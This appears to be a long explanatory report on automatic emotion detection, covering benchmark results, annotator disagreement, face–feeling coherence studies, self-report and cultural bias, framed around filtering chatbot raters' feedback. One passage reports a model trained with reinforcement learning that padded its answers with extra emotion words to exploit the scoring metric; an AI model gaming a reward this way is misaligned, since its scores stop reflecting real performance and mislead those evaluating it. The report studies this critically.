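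The two numbers measure different things. Four of the nine tests in MER-UniBench are about sentiment, meaning whether a speaker is positive or negative, which is easier to judge than whether someone feels contempt or disgust. Lian and colleagues' model scored 93.8 on one of the emotion tests and 63.1 on another, so the average depends heavily on which tests the designers included. The material also differs from podcasts. According to Peng and colleagues' list of sources, the 63.1 comes from scenes in the sitcom *Friends*, another test uses actors in a laboratory, and a third draws on films and television series. Unlike actors, who have to make feelings visible to an audience, a person reading two chatbot answers alone at a desk has no reason to show them.

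In November, Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) published a harder test called MIME in *Face Is Not All You Need*. It has 2,000 clips from film, television and social media datasets, divided evenly among seven emotions. Most clips are missing something, such as facial detail, the entire image or the sound. Jia and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models without training them on the task. Gemini 3.1 Flash did best, with an overall F1 of 46.6, and GPT-5.4 nano did worst, with 26.2.

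The results don't really support blaming the low scores on missing cues, because the best weighted F1 was only 48.1 even on clips with nothing removed. Gemini scored higher on clips with blurred facial detail (49.8) than on complete ones (44.8), probably because the groups contain different clips and some are harder than others. Several of the models were also small, cheap versions. The results more likely show that general-purpose models of this size, used without special training, are weak at naming the emotion even in complete clips. This matters because prompting such a model is the cheapest way to build a detector.

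MIME also shows how a model can do well on one emotion by overusing its label. Gemini's seemingly best result was finding 68% of the neutral clips, but its F1 of 0.41 for neutral implies that roughly seven in ten of its "neutral" answers were wrong. It found only 21% of the clips labelled disgust.

### Results for text

The largest recent comparison for text is *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a competition in which systems had to detect which of six emotions were present in each short text. Across 28 languages, the winning macro-F1 ranged from 0.926 for Hindi to 0.325 for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. It was 0.823 for English, 0.740 for German, 0.709 for Chinese and 0.386 for Swahili. One team came first in 20 of the languages by combining several large language models, so these gaps mostly don't reflect differences in skill between teams.

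The amount of training text the organisers supplied doesn't explain the gaps either, since Swahili had more (3,307 items) than English (2,768). Language models are trained on much less Swahili overall, which probably matters more. Label quality may matter too. When Muhammad and colleagues split the annotators into halves, the halves agreed between 60% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. A company that reports a single score for a "multilingual" detector may be averaging good results in English with very poor ones in Swahili.

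The Hindi score deserves some suspicion. The organisers built that dataset and the Marathi one, where the winning score was 0.884, mostly by asking people to make up emotional sentences on a topic such as family. Like posed faces, these sentences were produced to show an emotion. The English texts came from Reddit and are closer to what raters write, but people posting on Reddit usually try to make their feelings clear to strangers, while a rater who writes "still wrong, redo" does not.

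### What a majority vote hides

All these tests compare the detector's answer with a label that combines several people's judgments. In SemEval, an emotion counted as present if at least two annotators saw it and its average intensity, on a scale from 0 to 3, was above 0.5. Suppose five annotators read a complaint, and one rates its anger 2, another rates it 1, and the other three see none. The average is 0.6, so the complaint is labeled angry, and a detector that finds no anger is marked wrong even though most of the annotators found none either.

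A majority vote gives the same label to a clip that all five annotators hear as angry and one that only three hear as angry. The difference matters to a developer because nearly anyone would call the first speaker angry, while the second may just have a harsh voice.

This kind of disagreement is normal. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual votes in GoEmotions, a set of 58,011 Reddit comments with 28 possible labels and three to five annotators per comment. All the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments, and for 6.3%, no two annotators shared a label. With 28 labels, some of the disagreement is between similar ones, such as "annoyance" and "disapproval", but a feedback filter might rely on that kind of distinction.

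One way to measure disagreement is the entropy of the votes,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of votes for emotion k. It is 0 when everyone agrees and rises as the votes spread out. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1 and classes clips above 0.6 as highly disputed. For comparison, five votes split 2-1-1-1 among nine categories give about 0.61. In the newest release of MSP-Podcast, 20% of the training clips are above 0.6, as are 26% and 34% of the clips in two test sets. In the last of these, then, a third of the clips sound to five listeners like roughly four different things.

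Engineers have started to use the disputed clips instead of discarding them. Feng and colleagues trained their system to predict the whole spread of votes, so that a 3-2 split between anger and sadness became a target of 0.6 and 0.4. Lertpetchpun and colleagues added disputed clips from the validation data to their training set, and one version of their system got better at predicting arousal, valence and dominance. People who can't agree whether a voice is angry or disgusted may still agree that it is loud and unpleasant.

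A detector that reproduced human disagreement would let the developer act only on messages that nearly everyone would call angry. Inoshita and colleagues tested whether four language models could do this. They gave each model each of 2,000 comments 40 times, with varying amounts of randomness, and compared the spread (entropy) of its answers with that of the human votes. The correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24, so the models were only slightly less certain about comments that divided people. A much smaller model trained on GoEmotions reached 0.47. Inoshita and colleagues point out that random variation in a model's output differs from disagreement between people, so the method may underestimate the models. The four language models were also small by the standards of 2026.

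Three of the four models also chose disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than the annotators did, annoyance about 10 points more often, and neutral 12 to 14 points less often. A filter built on one of these models would label more of users' messages as displeased than human readers would. Adjusting the outputs afterwards closed up to 14% of the gap with the human votes.

Asking several models and trusting them when they agree is an unreliable fix. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three language models agreed unanimously on 85% of 1,350 passages of narrative text, while three people did so on only 63%. The models' majority matched the people's majority on 58% of all passages, and on 66% of those where the models were unanimous. The models share training data and tendencies, so when they all agree, they may be making the same mistake.

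### Raising the score without reading emotion better

A model trained to maximize a metric can exploit the metric's quirks. Lian and colleagues' AffectGPT-R1 reports one such quirk in tests that let a model answer with any emotion words. To score these answers, researchers use emotion wheels, diagrams that group related words, so that "furious" can match "angry". The scoring ignores synonyms of words already in the answer. Extra words therefore lower the score very little, and each one is another chance to match a correct label.

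Lian and colleagues used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the model began to produce long lists of emotion words. They tried three penalties for answers longer than the reference. One multiplies the score by the ratio of reference words to predicted words, so a six-word answer to a clip with three reference words keeps half its score.

Padding affected the results less than the story suggests. The starting model scored 62.5. After reinforcement learning it scored 68.4 without a penalty and between 67.4 and 68.1 with the various penalties. Padding therefore added at most a point, and something else added the other five or so. Some of that gain is presumably better recognition, but readers can't tell from the score how much is recognition and how much is closer adaptation to a particular group of annotators' word choices. Gao and colleagues address padding in the metric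 itself, which merges words with nearly the same meaning and penalizes lists that are too short or too long.

The usual F1 has the opposite flaw, because it can give a higher score to a model that names fewer signals. Ravi and colleagues give the example of a clip that raters marked with uncertainty and hesitation. A model that answers only "hesitation" has perfect precision and a recall of one half, for an F1 of 0.67. A model that answers "hesitation" and "confusion" has a precision and a recall of one half, for an F1 of 0.50, although confusion is close to uncertainty and the second answer arguably captures more of what the raters marked. Their own metric gives partial credit for related signals and more weight to labels with stronger support from the raters. It scores the first answer 0.57 and the second 0.80. The partial credit depends on numbers they set by hand, and they haven't checked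 whether people find the same mistakes equally bad.

### Agreement with observers, and when it is enough

Most of these tests use labels of perceived emotion, so even a perfect score would show only that a detector agrees with observers, as Ravi and colleagues say about their own benchmark. The observers also don't agree very well with each other. Even after training, Ravi and colleagues' raters had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.19 for interest and 0.25 for stress, where 1 is perfect agreement.

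This makes it easy for software to look better than a person. Ravi and colleagues' best general-purpose model scored 40.9 on video, and a smaller model that they trained on the benchmark's own data scored 44.0. Five individual human raters averaged 38.9 on a sample of the same clips. The reference pools the opinions of several people who could see the surrounding conversation, while the five raters and the models saw isolated clips. A single person's answers will differ from the pooled ones, while a model trained on the pooled answers can learn to approximate their average. Describing the product as "more accurate than a human" would therefore be misleading, even though it fits the scores. The five raters also marked at least one signal about half the time on clips where the reference recorded none.

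Muhammad and colleagues say their target is "the emotion most people believe the speaker might have felt", and for some purposes that is the right target. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot's apologies sound cold is asking about the impression they make, and there is no inner feeling behind them for the labels to miss. Ravi and colleagues first chose their signals for training salespeople, who have good reason to care how they come across, whatever they feel. If staff want to answer the angriest-sounding complaint letters first, they need a detector that agrees with them about which letters sound angry. In cases like these, the annotators' opinion is the right thing to measure, but it still matters whether the annotators resemble the people who will hear the chatbot or read the letters, and whether the detector is accurate enough.

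A developer could try to defend a feedback filter in the same way, by saying that it removes ratings given by people who sound angry and makes no claim about how they feel. That description would be honest, but a high benchmark score wouldn't show that the removed ratings were worse than the ones kept, because none of these benchmarks records whether anybody's judgement was right.

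## Checking detectors against what people say they feel

A detector's output can match observers' judgments perfectly and still be wrong about what the rater feels, if the observers are wrong too. To check, researchers record people's faces, bodies or writing, ask them what they felt, and compare the recordings with the answers.

### What a scowl has to show

A detector that infers felt anger from a scowl depends on two inferences. Anger has to produce a scowl most of the time, or the detector will miss most angry people. A scowl also has to come mostly from anger, or most of the detector's alarms will be false. The first can hold while the second fails. Suppose a camera records a rater at 1,000 moments during her shift, with these invented counts:

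| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not angry | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

She scowls in 40 of her 50 angry moments, or 80%. She also scowls in a fifth of the other moments, because she squints at small print and frowns when she concentrates, so only 40 of her 230 scowls, or 17%, come from anger. A scowl does raise the chance that she is angry from 5% to 17%, but a detector that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about five times in six.

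A sign of emotion can also be reliable but rare. A rater who throws a mug at her monitor is almost certainly angry, but a detector that relied on that sign alone would miss nearly all cases of anger.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) use "reliability" to mean how consistently an emotion produces an expression, not how well annotators agree. They use "specificity" to mean how exclusively an expression belongs to one emotion. They also ask whether either property holds in other situations and cultures.

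### Four theories of what faces show

Psychologists call the match between feeling, expression and bodily response coherence, and they disagree about how much of it to expect.

Paul Ekman's basic-emotion view holds that a few emotions, including anger, fear and happiness, each evolved with a characteristic expression. The theory allows some variation, so an angry person might widen her mouth as well as scowl, or scowl without moving her eyebrows. Its supporters attribute larger departures, like smiling in anger, to something other than the emotion, such as deliberate suppression or social rules about what to show. They therefore expect expressions to match feelings closely when a feeling is strong and nobody is hiding it. Few of them now defend a rigid version. Barrett and colleagues quote two supporters, Keltner and Cordaro, who deny any "one-to-one correspondence" between particular muscle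 movements and every experience of an emotion.

On Lisa Feldman Barrett's constructionist view, "anger" names a varied collection of episodes that people group together for some purpose. Someone who is angry may scowl, laugh, cry or go still, depending on the situation. This view predicts low coherence between anger and any single expression, and treats the variation as part of what anger is.

Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli defend a behavioural-ecology view, in which people use facial displays to influence others. An angry person can scowl to warn someone to back off, but so can a person who isn't angry. On this view, expressions should depend on who is watching and what the person wants from that audience, so they will match feelings only when feelings and social aims coincide. A rater alone at her desk may have little reason to scowl, unless she treats the chatbot as someone she can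 influence.

Semantic space theory, developed by Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, starts from data instead of a fixed list of emotions. Its supporters use statistics to work out how many kinds of feeling people can distinguish in reports, faces and voices. They expect to find many more than six, with no sharp boundaries between them. They also expect expressions to have similar meanings across cultures but to vary in strength.

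The theories imply different repairs for a detector that performs badly. If Ekman is right, better cameras and some allowance for suppression might be enough. If Barrett is right, the software needs information about the situation, which a sharper picture of the face won't provide. A behavioural ecologist would advise the developer to predict what the rater is about to do instead of looking for anger. Cowen and Keltner would want more categories and much more data.

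The theories are also hard to test against each other. Supporters of the basic-emotion view can attribute a missing scowl to suppression or weak emotion. Constructionists expect variation, so inconsistent results fit their theory with almost no adjustment. A developer doesn't have to settle this argument, because a detector needs some coherence between feeling and expression, whatever explains it.

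### How often the expected face appears

Barrett and colleagues conclude that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary widely between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation, and a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion. Their review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*.

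In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett estimated that people scowl in about 25% of their angry moments. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls. With Barrett's 25% in the table above, the rater would scowl in about 12 angry moments instead of 40. About one scowl in sixteen would come from anger, while the rater is angry in one moment in twenty overall, so the developer would learn almost nothing about the rater's anger from seeing a scowl. This result depends on how often the rater scowls when calm. That rate is invented here, and researchers measure such rates less often than they should.

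Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of the six emotions that basic-emotion researchers have studied most. The average effect size for an emotion and its complete predicted expression occurring together was 0.13. It rose to 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The correlation between how strongly people reported an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression averaged 0.30. The match was best for disgust and worst for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

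Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association is about 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the results of earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. Psychologists who dismissed it as too small would also have to dismiss most of their field's findings.

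Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected. To see what it is worth to a detector, suppose that both scores follow bell curves and the software uses a person's expression to guess whether her feeling is stronger or weaker than average. With a correlation of r, it guesses correctly with probability

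1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

For r = 0.30 this is about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. That would be a respectable result in a psychology journal, but a company that deleted people's feedback based on it would be wrong about two people in five.

Even actors, whose job is to show emotion, don't use a single facial expression for each one. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analyzed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios, which other people had rated for 13 categories of emotion. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately consistent and distinctive; those for anger were not. The actors were performing, so the study can't show what their faces do when they feel something. But it is evidence against the idea that suppression explains most of the variation, because actors have no reason to suppress emotions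 they are trying to portray.

### Whether the body gives a clearer answer

A developer who distrusts faces could use a wristband to measure pulse and sweat, which people can't easily fake, but these signals may not show which emotion a person feels. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 studies in which researchers induced emotions in a laboratory and measured responses such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductance. Average responses increased in 59.4% of the combinations of emotion and bodily measure, but the pattern of responses didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another.

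Responses also varied within each emotion. For 54% of the average effects, a moderate to substantial part of the variation between results was real and not just sampling error. The method of inducing the emotion, such as showing a film or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of that variation. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results made the average effects smaller still.

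Defenders of bodily signatures can argue that laboratory emotions, such as fear evoked by a photograph of a snake, are too weak, and that a distinctive pattern might appear only when the feeling is intense. Siegel and colleagues discuss this argument, and their data can't rule it out for rage or terror. But it gives little support to a feedback detector, since a rater's irritation with a bad summary is probably closer to a laboratory emotion than to terror.

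Siegel, Barrett and colleagues left measures of general arousal and pleasantness for a separate report, so their results don't rule out a wristband that detects when a rater is worked up. The results do suggest that the wristband couldn't distinguish anger, fear and delight.

### Faces in front of a webcam

Recent studies with automatic software come closer to what a developer would install. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Korean study that used iMotions, a commercial package for analysing faces. Participants sat alone at a laptop and watched joyful, sad, frightening and neutral clips from comedy shows, news broadcasts and YouTube. The researchers told them to experience the emotions naturally, then compared the software's scores with 148 participants' own ratings.

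The correlation was 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.14 for sadness, though the sadness result could easily be chance. By the formula above, the software would correctly place roughly 64% of people as more or less joyful than average, 59% as more or less anxious, and 55% as more or less sad. The correlation for anxiety was clear among men (0.31) but not among women (0.11). Women's faces also showed more joy than men's during the joyful clips, although their ratings of joy were not significantly higher. None of the clips was meant to make people angry, so the study doesn't test anger, the emotion that matters most for the swearing rater.

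The sad clips made most participants very sad, by their own account, but hardly changed their facial expressions. The median sadness rating was 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 9. On the study's logarithmic scale, the median score for negative expressions was 0.18, almost the same as the 0.17 for the neutral clips.

Poor measurement of the face doesn't explain the whole gap. Choi and colleagues had an experienced rater score 94 still frames and compared her scores with the software's. Agreement was 0.94 for joy and around 0.70 for the other expressions. So the software recognised smiles almost as she did, but the smiles correlated only moderately with reported joy. The frames showed recognisable expressions, so agreement on ordinary footage may be lower.

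Choi and colleagues began with 158 people and dropped ten. Three looked drowsy or kept covering their faces. The other seven had implausibly high scores for some facial movements. A manual check found that the software had misclassified some people's eyebrow shape or make-up as raised inner brows and scored them as sad. It had also misclassified naturally large eyes as widened, which it scored as fear, and the resting shape of some lips as disgust.

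Dropping these people was reasonable in a study of emotion, but it means the correlations slightly overstate the software's accuracy. Choi and colleagues also used a fairly high cut-off, an average above 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, so milder versions of the same mistake could have stayed in the data. An employer can't drop staff because the software misreads their faces. If it installed this software without checking for the problem, some of its raters would be wrongly recorded as sad throughout the workday.

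People have more reason to use facial expressions on a video call. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, Marx, Sachs and colleagues (2025) had 104 people talk in pairs over video about recent events that had made them angry, happy or sad. Listeners reported more of whichever emotion the conversation was about, but the software found a matching change in their faces only for joy. It seldom detected anger or sadness in any of the conversations. This fits the behavioural-ecology view rather well, since it is polite to smile at a happy story but not to scowl at someone describing a bad week.

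Trained people's ratings also differ from what people say they feel. Mulder, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues (*Facing ostracism*, 2023) filmed 4,813 ten-year-olds who believed, or at least imagined, that they were playing an online ball game with two other children. After a few throws, the other two stopped passing them the ball. Four coders scored sadness, anger and contempt in the recordings by moving a joystick and a throttle as they watched.

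Among the children who showed any negative expression, 87.9% showed more of it once the others had excluded them. But the expressions barely indicated which children had felt worse. The standardised association between negative expressions and the feelings children reported having during the game was 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was zero for their feelings a few minutes later, after the game.

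All these results compare one person with another, which may understate how closely faces track feelings, because some people are more expressive than others. Following the same person over time avoids this problem. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* (Sato and Saito, 2024) reviews experiments in which young adults rated a film moment by moment while electrodes recorded their facial muscles. The muscle that lowers the brow became more active as they rated the film less pleasant, and the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth became more active as they rated it more pleasant.

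A detector trained on each rater's habits might therefore do better than one that applied the same standard to everybody. But electrodes can register movements too slight for a webcam, and the relation was with pleasantness, not with anger or any other named emotion. Sato and Saito also found weaker coherence in older adults in two of the three studies that had compared age groups, both from their own lab. They speculate that the weaker coherence is a way of coping with emotion, but nobody has tested that.

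### The best evidence for reading faces

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) provides the most impressive evidence on the other side. The researchers collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of births, funerals, accidents, practical jokes, pets and landscapes. The participants included 1,332 people who took the survey in English, mostly in North America and Europe, and 61 in Japan. After each video, they chose from 34 emotions and rated how strongly they had felt each one they chose. Several of the researchers worked for Google or for Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-measuring software, so they had a commercial interest in the result, but the study is far larger than any its critics have produced.

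Cowen and colleagues described each recording with 102 numbers. Some came from people who watched the recording and named the emotions they saw, without knowing what the participant had been watching. The rest came from a neural network trained on similar judgements. The researchers then trained a linear model to predict from these numbers how people had reported feeling about each video, and tested it on videos it hadn't been trained on.

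They found 21 distinct kinds of experience in the reports, shared between the English and Japanese surveys, and could predict at least 12 of them from faces. With enough participants per video, the correlation between predicted and reported experience approached 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. For amusement, disgust, joy and surprise, it was above 0.9. These results are strong evidence against the view that faces have little to do with feelings. They also partly justify using observers' labels, because observers' impressions, averaged over many faces, correlated with what people said they had felt.

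A model trained on American faces failed to predict what Japanese participants said they felt, with a correlation of only 0.01. When Cowen and colleagues adjusted each country's scores for how strongly people there tended to show each expression, the correlation rose to 0.67. Japanese participants seem to have made similar faces for similar feelings, only less intensely. This favours Ekman, Cowen and Keltner over the constructionists, who expect the meaning of an expression to vary more across cultures. The Japanese data come from only 61 people, though. People in rich countries also watch many of the same films, so studies in small-scale societies matter too.

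The study's pilot and its instructions weaken the case for a feedback detector in particular. Some pilot participants had reported holding back their expressions, so Cowen and colleagues added an instruction: "React in a way that would allow others to understand your feelings." People who follow it are communicating on purpose. The result shows that people can make their feelings visible when asked, but nobody asks raters to do this at work.

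In this study, facial expressions could be used to tell amusement from joy and awkwardness from boredom, but not anger from sadness, which fell into a single dimension. A developer who tried to discard angry raters' marks would therefore risk also discarding those of a rater who had just read something sad.

### Why averages work when single faces don't

The correlations of 0.70 and 0.80 describe the average reaction to a video. With a single recording, the correlation fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Cowen and colleagues' own figures explain the drop. Let s be the share of the variation in one person's expression that reflects how people in general react to the video. The rest is particular to that person and that moment. When a researcher averages N people's expressions, the individual parts tend to cancel, and the shared part makes up

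S(N) = Ns / (Ns + 1 − s)

of the variation in the average. In the American data s was 0.145. The correlation with average experience is then about 0.70 × √S(N), which gives the following:

| Recordings averaged | Shared part, S(N) | Correlation with average experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.68 |

The value for one recording is close to the 0.26 that Cowen and colleagues measured. Averaging also removes much of the problem with eyebrows, because one person whose brows always look sad has little effect on the average of a hundred faces.

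This makes facial analysis much more promising for judging chatbot answers than for judging raters. A company could show the same two answers to a hundred volunteers and learn which one amused people more. The swearing rater gave one mark to one answer, so the sample size is one. Recording her for longer wouldn't solve this, because the extra footage would show her reactions to other answers.

The 0.26 measures how well one person's face predicts what viewers on average felt about the video, not how well it reveals that person's own feelings. A face could predict the average even if expressions and feelings were unrelated among people watching the same video. Suppose 100 people watch a comedy clip. Sixty smile and 60 feel amused, but the two are unrelated, so 36 do both. Another 100 watch a funeral, where ten smile, ten feel amused, and one does both. A smile would still predict higher average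 amusement, because 60 of the 70 people who smiled watched the comedy.

Across the two clips, smiling predicts amusement perfectly, because the clip with more smiles has more amused viewers. Among all 200 people, 37 of the 70 who smiled were amused (53%), compared with 33 of the 130 who didn't (25%), so smiling still predicts amusement, but less well. Within each clip, smiling doesn't predict amusement at all. Among the comedy viewers, for example, 60% of both those who smiled and those who didn't were amused.

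Cowen and colleagues found evidence against this extreme possibility. When they used a person's face to explain that person's report, about 70% of what it explained was specific to that individual and didn't show up in other viewers' faces. So faces carry information about their owners' feelings beyond what one could predict from the video. How much is unclear, because they didn't know how consistently people rated their own emotions and so couldn't say what the best possible score would be. They write that their findings do not support versions of the basic-emotion view that treat facial movements as diagnostic of a person's emotional state.

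A detector is useful to a developer only if it distinguishes between raters who read the same answer. The developer already knows which answer a rater was reading, just as the researcher in the hypothetical comedy example knows which clip was playing. If the answer contained an invented court case, most people who noticed would be annoyed, and a detector could score well just by picking up that predictable annoyance.

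### Reading feelings from text

Most raters type, so the comparison with self-report matters at least as much for text. In Labat and colleagues' customer-service chats, there was a wide gap between customers' labels and observers'. Li and colleagues found one in social media posts too. In their study, 123 people supplied and labelled 729 of their own posts. Six other people labelled each post. Three matched the author in age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts.

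| Labels from | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The language models beat the people only on recall. They found about half of the emotions that authors had chosen, while people found between a quarter and three in ten. When the models named an emotion, they were right no more often than people who resembled the author, and roughly six in ten of their labels were ones the author hadn't chosen. A filter using these models would therefore catch more of the anger, but its labels would be no more trustworthy. People similar to the author also did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity.

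The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024. Language models have improved so much since then that 0.40 is a poor guide to what a current one would score. Some of the errors must also be confusions between similar emotions, as with the GoEmotions annotators. A developer who only wants to separate pleased from displeased raters should expect better results.

But some of the gap will remain however good the models get, because people don't put everything they feel into writing. "Great, thanks" can end a conversation that went well or one that the user has given up on. A better model can use the earlier messages to estimate which is more likely, but it can't detect a feeling that affected nothing the person wrote.

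Li and colleagues' test is also easier in one respect than detecting what people felt, because the writers labelled the emotions their posts expressed. If readers often miss an emotion that a writer believes she put into her post, they are unlikely to do better with one she kept to herself.

### Whether people are right about their own feelings

Every result so far is measured against people's own answers. People are sometimes wrong about what they feel, so a company whose detector gave a different result could reply that the people were mistaken.

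Memory is one source of error in self-reports. Choi and colleagues' participants watched eight blocks of clips before rating any, then rated them from screenshots. Mulder and colleagues' children did an unrelated task before answering questions about the ball game. People also interpret scales differently, so one person's 6 for joy may be another's 8.

Inconsistency in people's reports makes a detector look less accurate than it is. Few of these studies measured the reliability of the reports, but suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.5, meaning that two independent reports of the same feeling would correlate at 0.5. Random error in the reports would then multiply the correlation between detector and reports by √0.5, or about 0.71. Durán and Fernández-Dols's average of 0.30 would correspond to about 0.42 with error-free reports, and the chance of correctly placing a person above or below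 average would rise from 60% to 64%. That is still too low to make acting on one person's score safe.

Self-reports contain systematic as well as random error, because people adjust their answers. In Mulder and colleagues' study, girls reported fewer negative feelings during the game than boys, and children with Moroccan parents reported fewer than children with Dutch parents, but their faces looked no less negative. Mulder and colleagues suspect that these children gave the answers they thought more acceptable, and recommend observing faces as a check.

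This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Expressions and reports hardly correlated across the whole sample, so similar faces are weak evidence of similar feelings. The girls may have minded less. Four years later, the children who had reported worse feelings had more emotional and behavioural problems, according to their parents, while those who had shown more negative expressions had fewer emotional problems. Both associations were tiny, but they give no reason to trust the children's expressions over their reports.

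There is also no third measure that could settle such disagreements, and self-report is the standard mainly because the alternatives are worse. Siegel and colleagues' results rule out bodily responses, the obvious candidate, because the body doesn't reliably indicate which emotion a person is having.

Inoshita (2026) argues in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* that the person should have the final say in any case. He defines the meaning of an emotional message as the spread of labels a population of annotators would give it. Some of the uncertainty about this spread shrinks as more annotators label the message, but some disagreement would remain however many there were. Real datasets have too few annotators to estimate that remaining disagreement well for a single message, and high confidence from a detector doesn't show that the detector has done so. Inoshita adds the moral premise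 that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about something the system cannot recover.

The statistical part of Inoshita's argument is sound, and it explains why a confidence of 0.95 may mean very little. But it concerns how observers disagree, and a rater might be no better than a detector at predicting how a thousand strangers would label her message. To conclude that people are the authority on their own feelings, Inoshita also has to assume that the rater knows the context better than anyone else. She usually does; she knows, for example, whether her landlord rang. This is less obvious late in a long shift, when a colleague may notice before she does that she has become short-tempered.

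The simplest way for a developer to use self-report would be to skip the detector and ask raters whether they are angry. People in the studies above had little to lose by answering honestly. But if raters learn that ticking "angry" gets their ratings discarded or their shifts cut, they will tick "calm", and their answers will become less accurate once the developer starts to depend on them.

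## Checking who is misread

If a detector misreads some groups of raters more often than others, a filter built on it changes whose feedback trains the chatbot. Companies often hire raters through a few vendors in a few countries, so a detector that misreads one group can misread most of a vendor's staff.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 marks from each of two groups of raters, all of them calm and judging honestly. The anger detector wrongly flags 10% of the first group's marks and 25% of the second group's. The filter leaves 900 and 750 marks, so the second group's share of the feedback falls from 50% to 45.5%. More generally, if a group supplies a share s of the marks and has a false-alarm rate of f₂, while everyone else has a rate of f₁, its share after filtering is

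s(1 − f₂) / [s(1 − f₂) + (1 − s)(1 − f₁)].

With the same error rates, a smaller group loses a larger fraction of its share of the marks. A group that supplied 10% of the marks would end up with 8.5%, a loss of about 15%, while the group that supplied half loses 9%.

The effect on the chatbot depends on how much the groups disagree. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second prefer a brisk answer to a warm one, the filter raises overall support for the brisk answer from 50% to 51.8%. If both groups have the same preferences, the filter doesn't change overall support. The effect on the raters could be more severe. Suppose every rater has her group's error rate, and the company drops anyone flagged on more than a fifth of her marks. After 500 marks each, nearly all of the second group would be gone and almost none of the first. This difference cannot be seen in the detector's average false-alarm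 rate, which is 17.5%.

### Judging people from another culture

Detectors learn from observers' labels, and observers read some people's emotions more accurately than others'. *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) combined studies of how well people recognise emotions within and across cultures. People did better than chance across cultures, but they were more accurate with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. This advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those living in the same country. Members of majority groups were also worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them. A dataset whose annotators come mostly from a country's majority may therefore have its least accurate labels on minority faces.

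Voices show the same pattern. Laukka and Elfenbein's *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* combined 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognized emotions better than chance across cultures, and did better with speakers from their own group. But *Vocal communication across cultures* notes that almost nobody has closely examined how the voices themselves differ between cultures. A developer would want to know about those differences before using a detector trained on American podcasts to score raters in Manila.

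### How a list of emotion words raises agreement

In many of these studies, people match a posed face to a word from a short list. According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's website, Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time. The list can produce some of this agreement. For example, if the choices are happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and neutral, a participant who can only distinguish pleasant, unpleasant and neutral faces would score 50%, compared with 17% for blind guessing. She would get every happy and neutral face right and guess among four words for the others. The list also gives her no way to answer that the person in the photograph is just looking at something.

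In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) directly tested the effect of emotion words. They compared 54 Himba herders from remote villages in Namibia with visitors to a Boston science museum. Participants sorted 36 photographs of six people, each posing six expressions, into piles of people who felt the same emotion. Half sorted freely, while the other half heard six emotion words first and were reminded of them during the task.

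Without the words, the Americans separated smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed the sad ones with the disgusted ones. The Himba separated smiling, wide-eyed and mostly neutral faces, but not scowls, pouts or wrinkled noses. The Himba also tended to describe their piles by actions, such as laughing or looking, while the Americans named emotions.

With the words, the Americans' piles matched all six intended expressions. In the Himba's piles, only the smiling and wide-eyed faces formed clear groups. On a simpler score of how consistently people kept matching expressions together, the words raised the average across both cultures only from 54% to 59%, which could be chance. The gap between the Americans (67%) and the Himba (50%) was much larger, so the words explain only part of the difference. The people in the photographs were African Americans, so the study tested how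 the Himba interpret American poses, not what their own faces do when they are angry.

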